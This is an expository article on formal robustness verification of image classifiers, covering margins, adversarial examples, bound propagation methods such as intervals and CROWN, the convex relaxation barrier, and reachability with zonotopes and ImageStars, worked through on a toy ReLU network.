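# Robustness verification of image classifiers and its extension to autoencoders and other networks

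## What does it mean to verify a classifier?

Robustness verification is a field of computer science concerned with proving, by calculation, that no small change to an input can change what a neural network does with it. Researchers developed its methods mainly on image classifiers, the networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck", and many standard test problems still use them. Researchers later extended the methods to networks that mark out the regions of an image, locate objects in it, or compress and rebuild it. The basic definitions all come from classifiers, for which they are also easiest to state.

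### Pixels in, scores out

A verifier treats an image as a list of numbers. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which are divided by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines an image classifier as a function $f$ that maps such a list to a list of scores, one per class. These scores, called logits, are the raw outputs before any conversion into probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit.

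A classifier can do very well on ordinary images and still fail on altered images that look the same to a person. Some networks correctly label more than 99.7% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that even the best of these networks are not robust, because a change invisible to the eye can make them give a wrong label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

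"Small change" needs a measure. The usual one is the maximum norm, written $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$: take the difference between two images at every pixel value and keep the largest. All images within distance ε of a given image $x_0$ form the perturbation set

$$B_\epsilon(x_0)=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}.$$

The literature calls this set the ε-ball, although it is shaped like a box, because each pixel value may independently move up or down by at most ε. Other norms are possible, but the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) attributes the popularity of the maximum norm to its linear constraints, which are easy to compute with.

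A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 2/255, which lets a stored value of 120 become anything from 118 to 122, a shift of less than one percent of the full brightness range. An image has 3,072 values, and five whole-number choices for each give roughly $10^{2147}$ different image files. A verifier normally treats the pixel values as continuous, so it must cover infinitely many inputs.

### Robustness as a list of margins

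Local robustness is the property that every image in the perturbation set gets the same, correct label. If $y$ is the correct class of $x_0$, the condition reads

$$\text{for all } x\in B_\epsilon(x_0):\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x)=y.$$

The "argmax" picks out the class with the highest logit, and it is awkward to calculate with. Verifiers therefore use an equivalent form. Class $y$ comes out on top exactly when it beats every rival separately, so for a network with $K$ classes local robustness amounts to $K-1$ conditions:

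$$f_y(x)-f_i(x)>0\quad\text{for every } i\neq y \text{ and every } x\in B_\epsilon(x_0).$$

The difference on the left is the margin of class $y$ over class $i$. A CIFAR-10 classifier has nine margins to check. A margin of zero counts as a failure, since two classes then share the top score.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compress the whole problem into the sign of one number, the smallest margin that occurs anywhere in the set:

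$$m^*=\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)}\ \min_{i\neq y}\ \bigl(f_y(x)-f_i(x)\bigr).$$

If $m^*$ is positive, the network is robust around $x_0$. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses a separate minimum for each rival class and requires all of them to be positive, which is equivalent. He also points out that no attack that stays inside the set can then succeed. This includes attacks nobody has invented yet, which is the main reason to want a proof.

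### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An adversarial attack takes less computation than verification. It searches the perturbation set for an image that the network mislabels. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts from an image in the set, computes how to change the pixels to increase the network's error, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back into the set if it has left, and repeats. One mislabeled image is enough to prove that the network is not robust on that set, because anyone can run the network on the image and check the label.

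A search that finds no adversarial example settles much less than one that does, because either the network is robust or the attack was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for detecting weak attacks. The test replaces only the network's last layer, using a new two-class layer trained to separate images well inside the ε-ball from images on its boundary. When the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, the altered network has adversarial examples in known places. An attack that finds none of them should not be trusted on the original network either. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues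 broke the other two with stronger attacks.

A strong attack can succeed far more often than a weak one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) compares two attacks on the same defended classifier for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. AutoAttack, a widely used standard suite, succeeded at most 52% of the time. An attack adapted to this defence using existing techniques succeeded more than 85% of the time. An evaluation based on AutoAttack alone would therefore have put the share of images on which the classifier was robust at about 48%, when it was below 15%.

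Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) even produced the misleading case on purpose. In *SoundnessBench*, they trained 26 networks with two conflicting aims: to give a wrong label at chosen points inside the ε-ball, and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples. The networks are demonstrably not robust around the corresponding images, yet the usual attacks find no adversarial examples there.

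A verifier avoids this trap by computing a guarantee that holds for the whole perturbation set, normally a lower bound on each margin, instead of sampling. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, gives a simple version of the argument. Its certificate starts from an interval for each logit that is guaranteed to contain the logit's value for every input in the set. Comparing the ends of these intervals can then replace a check of infinitely many images. For example, if the correct class's logit is always at least 3.1 and no other logit ever exceeds 2.8, the label cannot change anywhere in the set. If the correct class's interval overlaps another, the check is inconclusive, because the intervals may be wider than they need to be.

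### Three verdicts

Robustness verification is a special case of checking a network against a specification, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The verifier must show that every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second. An input for which this fails is a counterexample. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a minimal example, a function that returns its input unchanged. If the input can be any number within 0.1 of 1 and the output must be at least 1, then 0.99 is a counterexample.

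For local robustness, the input condition is that the input lies in the ε-ball, the output condition is that every margin is positive, and a counterexample is an adversarial example. The verifier returns one of three verdicts, which are proved, violated or unknown. Some papers code these as numbers, such as 1, −1 and 0 in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025).

Many verification tools answer "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, when they have proved a property. The specification file describes a counterexample, and the tool searches for an input that fits the description. If no such input exists, the description is unsatisfiable and the network is robust. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) make this convention part of the new version of the field's common specification language. A solver either declares the query unsatisfiable or returns an input that satisfies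 it. The annual competition for verifiers follows the same convention. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as one specification, one network and one time limit, and award points as shown in the last column of the table.

| Verdict | What the tool has established | Typical answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
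| Proved | every margin is positive on the whole set | unsat | 10 |
| Violated | one input has a margin of zero or less | sat, with the input | 10 |
| Unknown | nothing | unknown, timeout or error | 0 |

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. When two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must provide a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They need a rule like this because the true answer to an instance is generally not known in advance, and even leading verifiers sometimes contradict each other, as König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*.

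A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers are typically still sound, but they leave some instances undecided. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because computing $m^*$ exactly is NP-hard, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

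Papers define soundness and completeness slightly differently. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, soundness concerns only the answer "holds", while a complete solver must never answer "unknown" and must be right whenever it answers "violated". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead makes it part of soundness that counterexamples are genuine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) counts a verifier as complete if it recognises every true property as true. For example, a tool that overestimates the possible outputs and answers "violated" as soon as its estimate touches the forbidden region can be sound by the survey's definition, even though some of its "violated" answers are wrong.

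### A network that rebuilds its input

The definition of a specification does not require the output to be a label, so it also covers autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns an image of $n$ numbers into a much shorter list, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into $n$ numbers. An MNIST image with 784 pixels might pass through a code of 32 numbers, so the network has to keep what matters about the digit and drop the rest. The perturbation set around an input image is the same box as before. The output condition is harder to choose, because a reconstructed image has no correct class or rival classes, and therefore no margins. It is not obvious which image the reconstruction should stay close to, or how close. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer only to the input and output of a single network. The new version by Roy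 and colleagues also allows conditions on values inside the network, and they name the codes of encoder-decoder networks as one use for this.

### A classifier small enough to verify by hand

A toy network makes the definitions concrete, and it is small enough that the exact answer is available for comparison with what the verification methods compute. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between −1 and 1. In other words, the given input is (0, 0) and ε is 1. The single hidden layer has two neurons with the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

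$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The three logits are

$$y_1=2.5,\qquad y_2=h_1+h_2,\qquad y_3=h_2-h_1,$$

and class 1 is correct. In the notation of VNN-LIB 1.0, which counts from zero, the core of the specification is three lines long:

```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2)))
```

The last line describes the failure: class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1.

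An attack would try some points. At the centre, both hidden neurons are zero and class 1 leads by 2.5. The logits are 2.5, 2 and −2 at the corner (1, 1) and 2.5, 2 and 2 at (1, −1), so the lead shrinks to 0.5 at both. At the two left corners it is 2.5 again. None of these five points is a counterexample, but testing five points out of infinitely many cannot prove that no counterexample exists.

For a proof, look at which neurons are switched on.

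- If both are on, then $h_1+h_2=(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which is at most 2.
- If only $h_1$ is on, the sum is $x_1+x_2$, at most 2.
- If only $h_2$ is on, the sum is $x_1-x_2$, again at most 2.
- If both are off, the sum is 0.

So $y_2$ never exceeds 2, and the margin of class 1 over class 2 is never below 0.5. The corner (1, 1) attains this bound, so it is exact. Since $h_1$ is never negative, $y_3=h_2-h_1$ never exceeds $y_2=h_1+h_2$, and the margin over class 3 is also at least 0.5. Therefore $m^*$ is 0.5, and the network is robust. A solver given the three lines above should return "unsat".

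The argument depends on the two neurons never reaching 2 at the same input. Each can reach 2 separately, but $x_2$ raises one and lowers the other.

### What the proof covers

This proof covers only one input, one perturbation set and one network, and must be redone if any of them changes. With a general ε in place of 1, the same steps show that $y_2$ reaches at most 2ε, so the first counterexample appears at ε = 1.25. Some algorithms compute this critical radius instead of a yes or no. If the network were changed so that $y_1$ is 1.9, the point (1, 0) would be a counterexample, since $y_2$ equals 2 there. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which the computer running the network may not reproduce.

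To evaluate a classifier as a whole, researchers run the verifier on many test images and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly and that the verifier proves robust at a stated ε. The share labeled correctly without perturbations is called clean accuracy. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the verifier proves 600 of these robust, finds counterexamples for 200 and runs out of time on 100. Clean accuracy is then 90% and certified accuracy is 60%. The true share of robust images is between 60% and 70%, because the 100 unresolved images may or may not be robust. A better verifier can therefore raise certified accuracy without any change to the network.

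Even a certified accuracy of 100% would cover only the perturbation sets around the test images. Fijalkow and Gupta would like a guarantee for every real-life image of every category, but it is unclear how to write "every real-life image" as a formula. They proposed drawing random images from a generative network and requiring that, with high probability, every small change to the random numbers behind an image still yields an image that the classifier labels correctly. They estimated that a decent check would take tens of thousands of local proofs, each lasting from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so they searched for counterexamples instead. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, global robustness verifiers still cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can, and global robustness is commonly estimated from the ε-balls around a finite set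 of inputs.

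## How are the outputs for all perturbed images bounded?

Verifiers compute lower bounds on the margins by bound propagation, which uses guaranteed limits on each layer's values to compute limits for the next layer. The fastest methods keep a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, while tighter methods keep linear functions of the input. All of these methods are sound, so the only effect of looser bounds on the verdicts is that more of them are "unknown".

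### Two numbers per neuron

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each pixel value, $x_0-\epsilon$ to $x_0+\epsilon$, and computes a range for every neuron in turn. It needs one rule for each kind of layer.

An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds constants, $z=Wx+b$. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the incoming ranges by a vector of centres $\mu$ and a vector of radii $r$. The outgoing ranges then have

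$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The radii can only add up, because the rule assumes that every input moves in whichever direction pushes the sum furthest. ReLU is simpler. It never decreases when its input increases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends, and $[l,u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$.

The toy classifier from the previous section has inputs between −1 and 1 and hidden neurons $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Both ReLU inputs have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they lie in [−2, 2], and both neurons lie in [0, 2]. The score of class 2 is $h_1+h_2$, so it is at most 4. Class 1 always scores 2.5. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and the verdict is "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.5.

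The error arises when the last layer adds the two hidden ranges, although neither is too wide on its own. The two neurons never reach 2 at the same input, but the sum of their ranges includes that case because separate ranges don't record that the neurons share inputs.

The margin over class 3 is $2.5+h_1-h_2$. The intervals give it a lower bound of 2.5 + 0 − 2 = 0.5, which is its exact minimum. This bound is positive, so intervals are enough to verify one of the two margins.

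Gowal and colleagues avoid part of the loss of precision by merging the margin with the last layer's weights before computing any bounds. In the toy classifier, $y_2$ lies in [0, 4] and $y_3=h_2-h_1$ in [−2, 2], so subtracting the two ranges puts $y_2-y_3$ in [−2, 6]. Merging first gives $y_2-y_3=2h_1$, which lies in [0, 4]. This adds almost no computation, but it helps only at the last layer. In a deep network, every earlier layer adds its own error to ranges that are already too wide, and Gowal and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as often loose for arbitrary networks. Networks trained with interval bounds are an exception, which a later section covers. Interval bounds are attractive because computing them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice on an ordinary image.

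### Lines instead of ranges

A verifier can keep track of shared inputs by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which does this. DeepPoly, published by another group in 2019, uses the same idea.

Suppose that the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron lies in $[l,u]$. If $l\ge 0$, the output equals $z$, and if $u\le 0$, the output is 0. Both cases are linear already and cost no precision. Only an unstable neuron, with $l<0<u$, has a kink inside its range. CROWN encloses it between two lines:

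$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 keeps it below the graph. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that current verifiers still use this pair of lines, and calls the area between the lines and the ReLU's graph the relaxation error.

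The verifier then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace every neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line and every neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result can only be smaller than the true margin.
3. Express the result through the previous layer's neurons and repeat, until only pixel values remain.
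4. Take the minimum of this linear function over the perturbation set.

The last step has a closed formula. A function $a\cdot x+c$ is smallest when each pixel moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so

$$\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)}(a\cdot x+c)=a\cdot x_0+c-\epsilon\sum_i|a_i|.$$

In the toy classifier both hidden neurons have $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so each upper line is $z/2+1$. Substituting the two sums gives

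$$h_1+h_2\ \le\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\ =\ x_1+2\ \le\ 3.$$

The input $x_2$ cancels, which could not happen with intervals. The lower bound on the margin rises from −1.5 to −0.5, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness. For a general ε, the upper bound on the score of class 2 is 4ε with intervals and 3ε with lines, while the true maximum is 2ε. Intervals can therefore rule out class 2 for ε below 0.625 and lines for ε below about 0.83, although the network is robust up to 1.25.

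Most of the computation goes into finding $l$ and $u$, the limits of each neuron's range. The lines for a neuron depend on this range, so the verifier must first bound every neuron in the earlier layers, treating each one as an output and substituting backwards from it. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the complexity as $O(m^2n^3)$, which is polynomial.

They measured the benefit on 100 images per network, each with one randomly chosen rival class. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average ε of 0.00169 in the maximum norm, against 0.00134 for Fast-Lin, an earlier method that forces the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. CROWN took about 17 seconds per image and Fast-Lin nine. The 26% gain is worth the extra time, but 0.00169 is less than half of one brightness level out of 255, and the common test setting of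 2/255 is more than four times as large.

### Choosing the lower slope

The class 2 margin involves only upper lines. The class 3 margin, $2.5+h_1-h_2$, also needs a lower line, because $h_1$ has a positive weight. Substituting $h_1\ge\alpha(x_1+x_2)$ and the upper line for $h_2$ gives

$$2.5+h_1-h_2\ \ge\ 1.5+(\alpha-\tfrac12)\,x_1+(\alpha+\tfrac12)\,x_2,$$

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is

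$$1.5-\left|\alpha-\tfrac12\right|-(\alpha+\tfrac12).$$

At α = 1, this lower bound is −0.5, so the result is "unknown". At α = 0, the bound is 0.5, which is the exact minimum and proves that the margin is positive. Every slope α up to 0.5 gives the same bound, and any slope below 0.75 still gives a positive one.

CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if $u\ge|l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the toy classifier, $u$ and $|l|$ are both 2, so all slopes leave the same area. CROWN then uses a slope of 1, and verification fails. Fast-Lin would use 0.5 and succeed. Plain intervals would also succeed, as the earlier calculation showed, although they are a cruder method. Minimising the area is reasonable when nothing else is known, but the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded.

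Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore made the slopes adjustable in *Fast and Complete*. Their method, now called α-CROWN, computes the bound, calculates how it changes with each α, adjusts the slopes to improve it, and repeats. This resembles training a network and runs on the same graphics processors. It can stop at any time because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The slopes also affect the ranges $[l,u]$ of neurons in later layers, so the method can tighten those ranges and the final bound together.

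On the toy classifier α-CROWN proves the class 3 margin. It cannot improve the class 2 margin, whose bound contains no α at all.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A verifier can enclose a ReLU more tightly than two lines do by keeping both lower limits, $h\ge 0$ and $h\ge z$, along with the upper line. The three constraints form a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. This triangle relaxation turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that standard solvers can solve exactly.

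Xu and colleagues explain that, for fixed ranges $[l,u]$, α-CROWN with the best slopes reaches the same bound as the linear program with triangles. It can even give a tighter bound than a linear program whose ranges come from a method that needs less computation, because it also improves the ranges. In the toy classifier, the triangles still allow $h_1=h_2=1.5$ at the input (1, 0), where the true value of both neurons is 1, so the sum is again 3 and the margin bound stays at −0.5.

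Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to the large family of verifiers that replace each activation function with a convex region around its graph, including CROWN, DeepPoly and intervals. None of them can give tighter bounds than the tightest such region, which for ReLU is the triangle. They also proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, a reformulation in which any candidate solution yields a valid bound.

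Salman and colleagues tested whether the limit matters in practice. They solved separate linear programs for the lower and upper end of every hidden neuron's range, and then for each margin. This took more than 22 years of processor time in total on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The table shows some of their MNIST results, converted to shares of test images. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the exact solver had a time limit of one hour.

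| Training and ε | Proved by fast linear bounds | Proved by the best triangle relaxation | Proved by an exact solver | Attack found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| With relaxed bounds, 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

In the second row, the exact solver proved robustness for 27 percentage points more of the images than the best triangle relaxation did. The network is robust around those additional images, but no verifier within the framework can prove it, even with unlimited computing time. The third row is very different because training had adapted that network to relaxed bounds.

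Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that the relaxations could certify. The exact results in the table show that the relaxations account for a good share of that gap, though part of it may be due to weak attacks.

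In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the loss into error from drawing lines over a region ("functional loss") and error from using too large a region ("geometric loss"). By their analysis, α-CROWN has only geometric loss, because for given ranges its best lines give the exact minimum over all combinations of values in those ranges.

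In the toy classifier, the intervals allow every pair of sums $(z_1,z_2)$ in a square from −2 to 2, but the pairs that occur form a diamond with half the area and corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). CROWN's lines have to remain valid at the square's corner (2, 2), where $h_1+h_2$ would be 4, even though no input produces that pair. If the bound had to hold only on the diamond, the constant 2 would be a valid upper bound.

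### Bounding several neurons together

One answer is to add constraints that involve more than one neuron. The toy classifier needs only one, $h_1+h_2\le 2$. A verifier can derive it in the same way as the hand proof in the previous section, by bounding the sum for each on/off combination of the two neurons and keeping the weakest bound. With this constraint, the margin over class 2 becomes 0.5, and the verifier proves the network robust.

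This is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with every neuron in the group, and a large network has many possible groups. Existing multi-neuron verifiers generate such constraints throughout the network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only two or three neurons at a time, all in one layer. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from the heuristics that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. For each group they consider sums in which every neuron has weight −1, 0 or 1 and at least two weights are nonzero. There are $3^d-2d-1$ such sums for $d$ neurons, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so they stop at three.

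Their worked example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, and the aim is to prove that its output is never negative. DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, so it narrowly fails to prove this. Eight constraints on the two neurons of the second hidden layer tighten the bounds to 0.1 and 26.1, which proves that the output is never negative.

Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, an established verifier, and ran it on 344 queries about small fully connected MNIST networks with several kinds of activation function. They checked whether any output could move by more than a set amount δ, which is slightly different from checking whether the label stays the same. Each query had a time limit of just under four hours.

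| First round of bounds | Queries solved | Solved on the 8-layer leaky-ReLU network (of 100) | Solved on the bilinear and softmax network (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 33 | 10 |
| Constraints on a few chosen neurons | 301 | 98 | 29 |
| Constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 0 | 36 |

The 49% gain over DeepPoly is large but uneven, since 65 of the 99 additional queries solved come from the network in the middle column. On the network in the last column, constraining nearly all neurons worked best and solved every query, taking almost two hours per query on average. The new method often slowed down easy queries, which DeepPoly alone could have solved. Shmuel and Katz also wrote the all-neuron version themselves, and they leave a comparison with leading multi-neuron tools, such as PRIMA and k-ReLU, to future work. The experiment supports focusing on a few well-chosen neurons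 in Marabou, but it doesn't establish how the method would compare with the strongest verifiers or perform on larger image networks.

A verifier can also get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle is optimal only when the verifier treats a ReLU as a function of one number, its input sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) obtains a tighter relaxation by using the individual values that enter the sum. Its fast propagation method outperformed the best possible triangle-based one in its experiments. In the toy classifier, $x_1\le 1$ implies $h_1\le 1+x_2$ and $h_2\le 1-x_2$, each of which involves only one neuron. Adding them gives $h_1+h_2\le 2$, the exact bound.

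### Cost and tightness side by side

The table lists what each method computes for the toy classifier, where the true minimum is 0.5 for both margins.

| Method | Bound on margin over class 2 | Bound on margin over class 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.5 | about two runs of the network |
| CROWN, fixed slopes | −0.5 | −0.5 | polynomial, $O(m^2n^3)$ |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | 0.5 | the CROWN computation, repeated for each adjustment of the slopes |
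| Triangle relaxation | −0.5 | 0.5 | one linear program per bound, two per neuron for the tightest ranges |
| Joint constraint on both neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | doubles with each neuron added to a group |

Tighter bounds can take longer to compute, and a verifier may work better if that time is used for something else. Semidefinite programming, for example, can describe relations between neurons that the triangles miss, but Chiu and colleagues report that it becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles networks with millions. Their method brings some of that precision to bound propagation, although the gains they report are for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. For perturbations measured in the maximum norm, many verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting, which means they divide the problem into cases and bound each case again. Speed then matters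 as much as tightness because one image may require thousands of bounds.

All the linear methods give looser bounds as ε grows. A larger perturbation set makes more neurons unstable and widens the input range of each unstable neuron, which makes the neuron's triangle larger.

### From one classifier to any computation graph

Backward substitution needs only a linear lower and upper bound for each operation, so it also works for networks that are not classifiers or whose layers do not form a simple chain. Zhang and colleagues derived these bounds for ReLU and for the S-shaped functions sigmoid, tanh and arctan. Where an S-shaped curve bends downwards, any tangent lies above it and a line joining the two ends of the range lies below it. Where it bends upwards, the tangent gives the lower bound and the joining line gives the upper bound. If the range includes both parts, a short numerical search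 finds suitable tangents. Shmuel and Katz give a rule for the absolute value, whose lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope from −1 to 1.

The software library auto_LiRPA automates the rest. Its name refers to "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", the collective term for CROWN, DeepPoly and related methods. The library treats a network as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each connection passes a result to the next operation. It works backwards through the graph from the output and applies the rule for each operation. If a result feeds into two later operations, the library adds up the coefficients from both routes. This happens in residual networks, where a layer's input is also added to its output. Software for training networks computes derivatives in much the same way.

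A researcher who designs a new network therefore does not have to derive new bounds for it, provided that the library has a rule for every operation. The developers' list of what the library supports, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, includes convolutions, pooling, recurrent networks, transformers, and trigonometric functions. The α,β-CROWN verifier, which took first place in the 2026 competition, uses auto_LiRPA for its bounds and adds splitting. However, a rule for an operation does not guarantee a useful bound. The attention layers of transformers multiply varying quantities together, and these products are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU.

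The output condition determines only the starting weights of the backward pass. To bound a classifier's margin, the correct class gets a weight of 1 and the rival class gets −1. For a network that returns an image, a weight of 1 on a single pixel gives that pixel's lower bound, and a weight of −1 gives the negative of its upper bound. An MNIST classifier requires nine margin bounds, while a network that reconstructs the 784-pixel image requires 1,568 bounds, two per pixel, if the specification limits each pixel separately.

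## How is a whole set of images passed through a network?

Bound propagation computes one number at a time, such as a lower bound on one margin. Reachability analysis computes a whole set of outputs instead, and the verifier then checks whether this set meets a forbidden region. The true set of outputs for a perturbation set is the reachable set,

$$\mathcal R=\{f(x) : x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)\}.$$

The forbidden region, or unsafe set, contains every output that violates the specification. For local robustness, these are the lists of logits in which another class's logit is at least as large as the correct class's. The network is robust exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set share no points.

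The verifier works layer by layer, using the output set of each layer as the input set of the next. Computing the reachable set exactly can take too long, so most tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, the network is robust. If they overlap, the verifier returns "unknown". Interval bound propagation, the simplest case, uses a box as its set. Other shapes can exclude impossible combinations of values, such as (2, 2) for the toy classifier's hidden neurons.

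### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ plus a weighted sum of vectors $g_i$, the generators, where each weight ranges freely from −1 to 1:

$$\Bigl\{\,c+\sum_i \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1\le\beta_i\le 1\Bigr\}.$$

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube. The weight on each generator is one coordinate in the cube, and the generators determine how the cube projects onto the space of neurons. All zonotopes are symmetric about their centre.

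A star set uses the same kind of sum but puts linear constraints on the weights:

$$x=c+\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i v_i\quad\text{such that } P(\alpha)\text{ holds},\qquad P(\alpha):\ C\alpha\le d.$$

Because a constraint can link several weights, a star set can take any convex shape with flat sides. A triangle, for example, can be a star set but not a zonotope.

The ε-ball around an image fits both definitions. Its centre is the image $x_0$, and it has one generator per pixel value, with ε in that position and zeros elsewhere, so a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 generators. An affine layer $Wx+b$ can be applied to the set exactly. The centre $c$ becomes $Wc+b$, each generator $v_i$ becomes $Wv_i$, and the constraints on the generators' weights don't change.

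Another advantage of star sets is that a verifier can cut them. To keep only the points with $a\cdot x\le b$, it adds the constraint $\sum_i (a\cdot v_i)\,\alpha_i\le b-a\cdot c$, and the result is again a star set. *NNV* (2020), which introduced the tool of that name, points out that both operations are easier on star sets than on polyhedra. A zonotope usually stops being a zonotope when cut, but the extremes of $a\cdot x$ over it have closed formulas. The minimum, for example, is $a\cdot c-\sum_i|a\cdot g_i|$. To find the extremes over a star set, the verifier has to solve linear programs.

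Zonotopes and star sets both come from the study of computer-controlled physical systems. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* traces zonotopes to a 2005 paper by Girard and their first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues presented exact and approximate star-set algorithms for neural networks in 2019.

### Images as centre and generators

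*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapted star sets to image classifiers. In an ImageStar, the centre and all the generators are images, with a height, a width and colour channels. The verifier can therefore apply a network's image operations to them directly.

The paper's running example is a 4 × 4 greyscale image in which one pixel has the value 4 + α, with α between −2 and 2. The other pixels in the same 2 × 2 block are 3, 2 and 0. The centre image has a 4 at the varying pixel, and the only generator image has a 1 there and zeros everywhere else.

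A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over the image and adds a constant, the bias. The verifier applies the filter with its bias to the centre and without the bias to each generator. Average pooling replaces each block by its mean, so the example block becomes 2.25 + 0.25α. The verifier handles fully connected and batch normalisation layers in the same way. All of these layers are affine, so each one maps an ImageStar exactly to another ImageStar.

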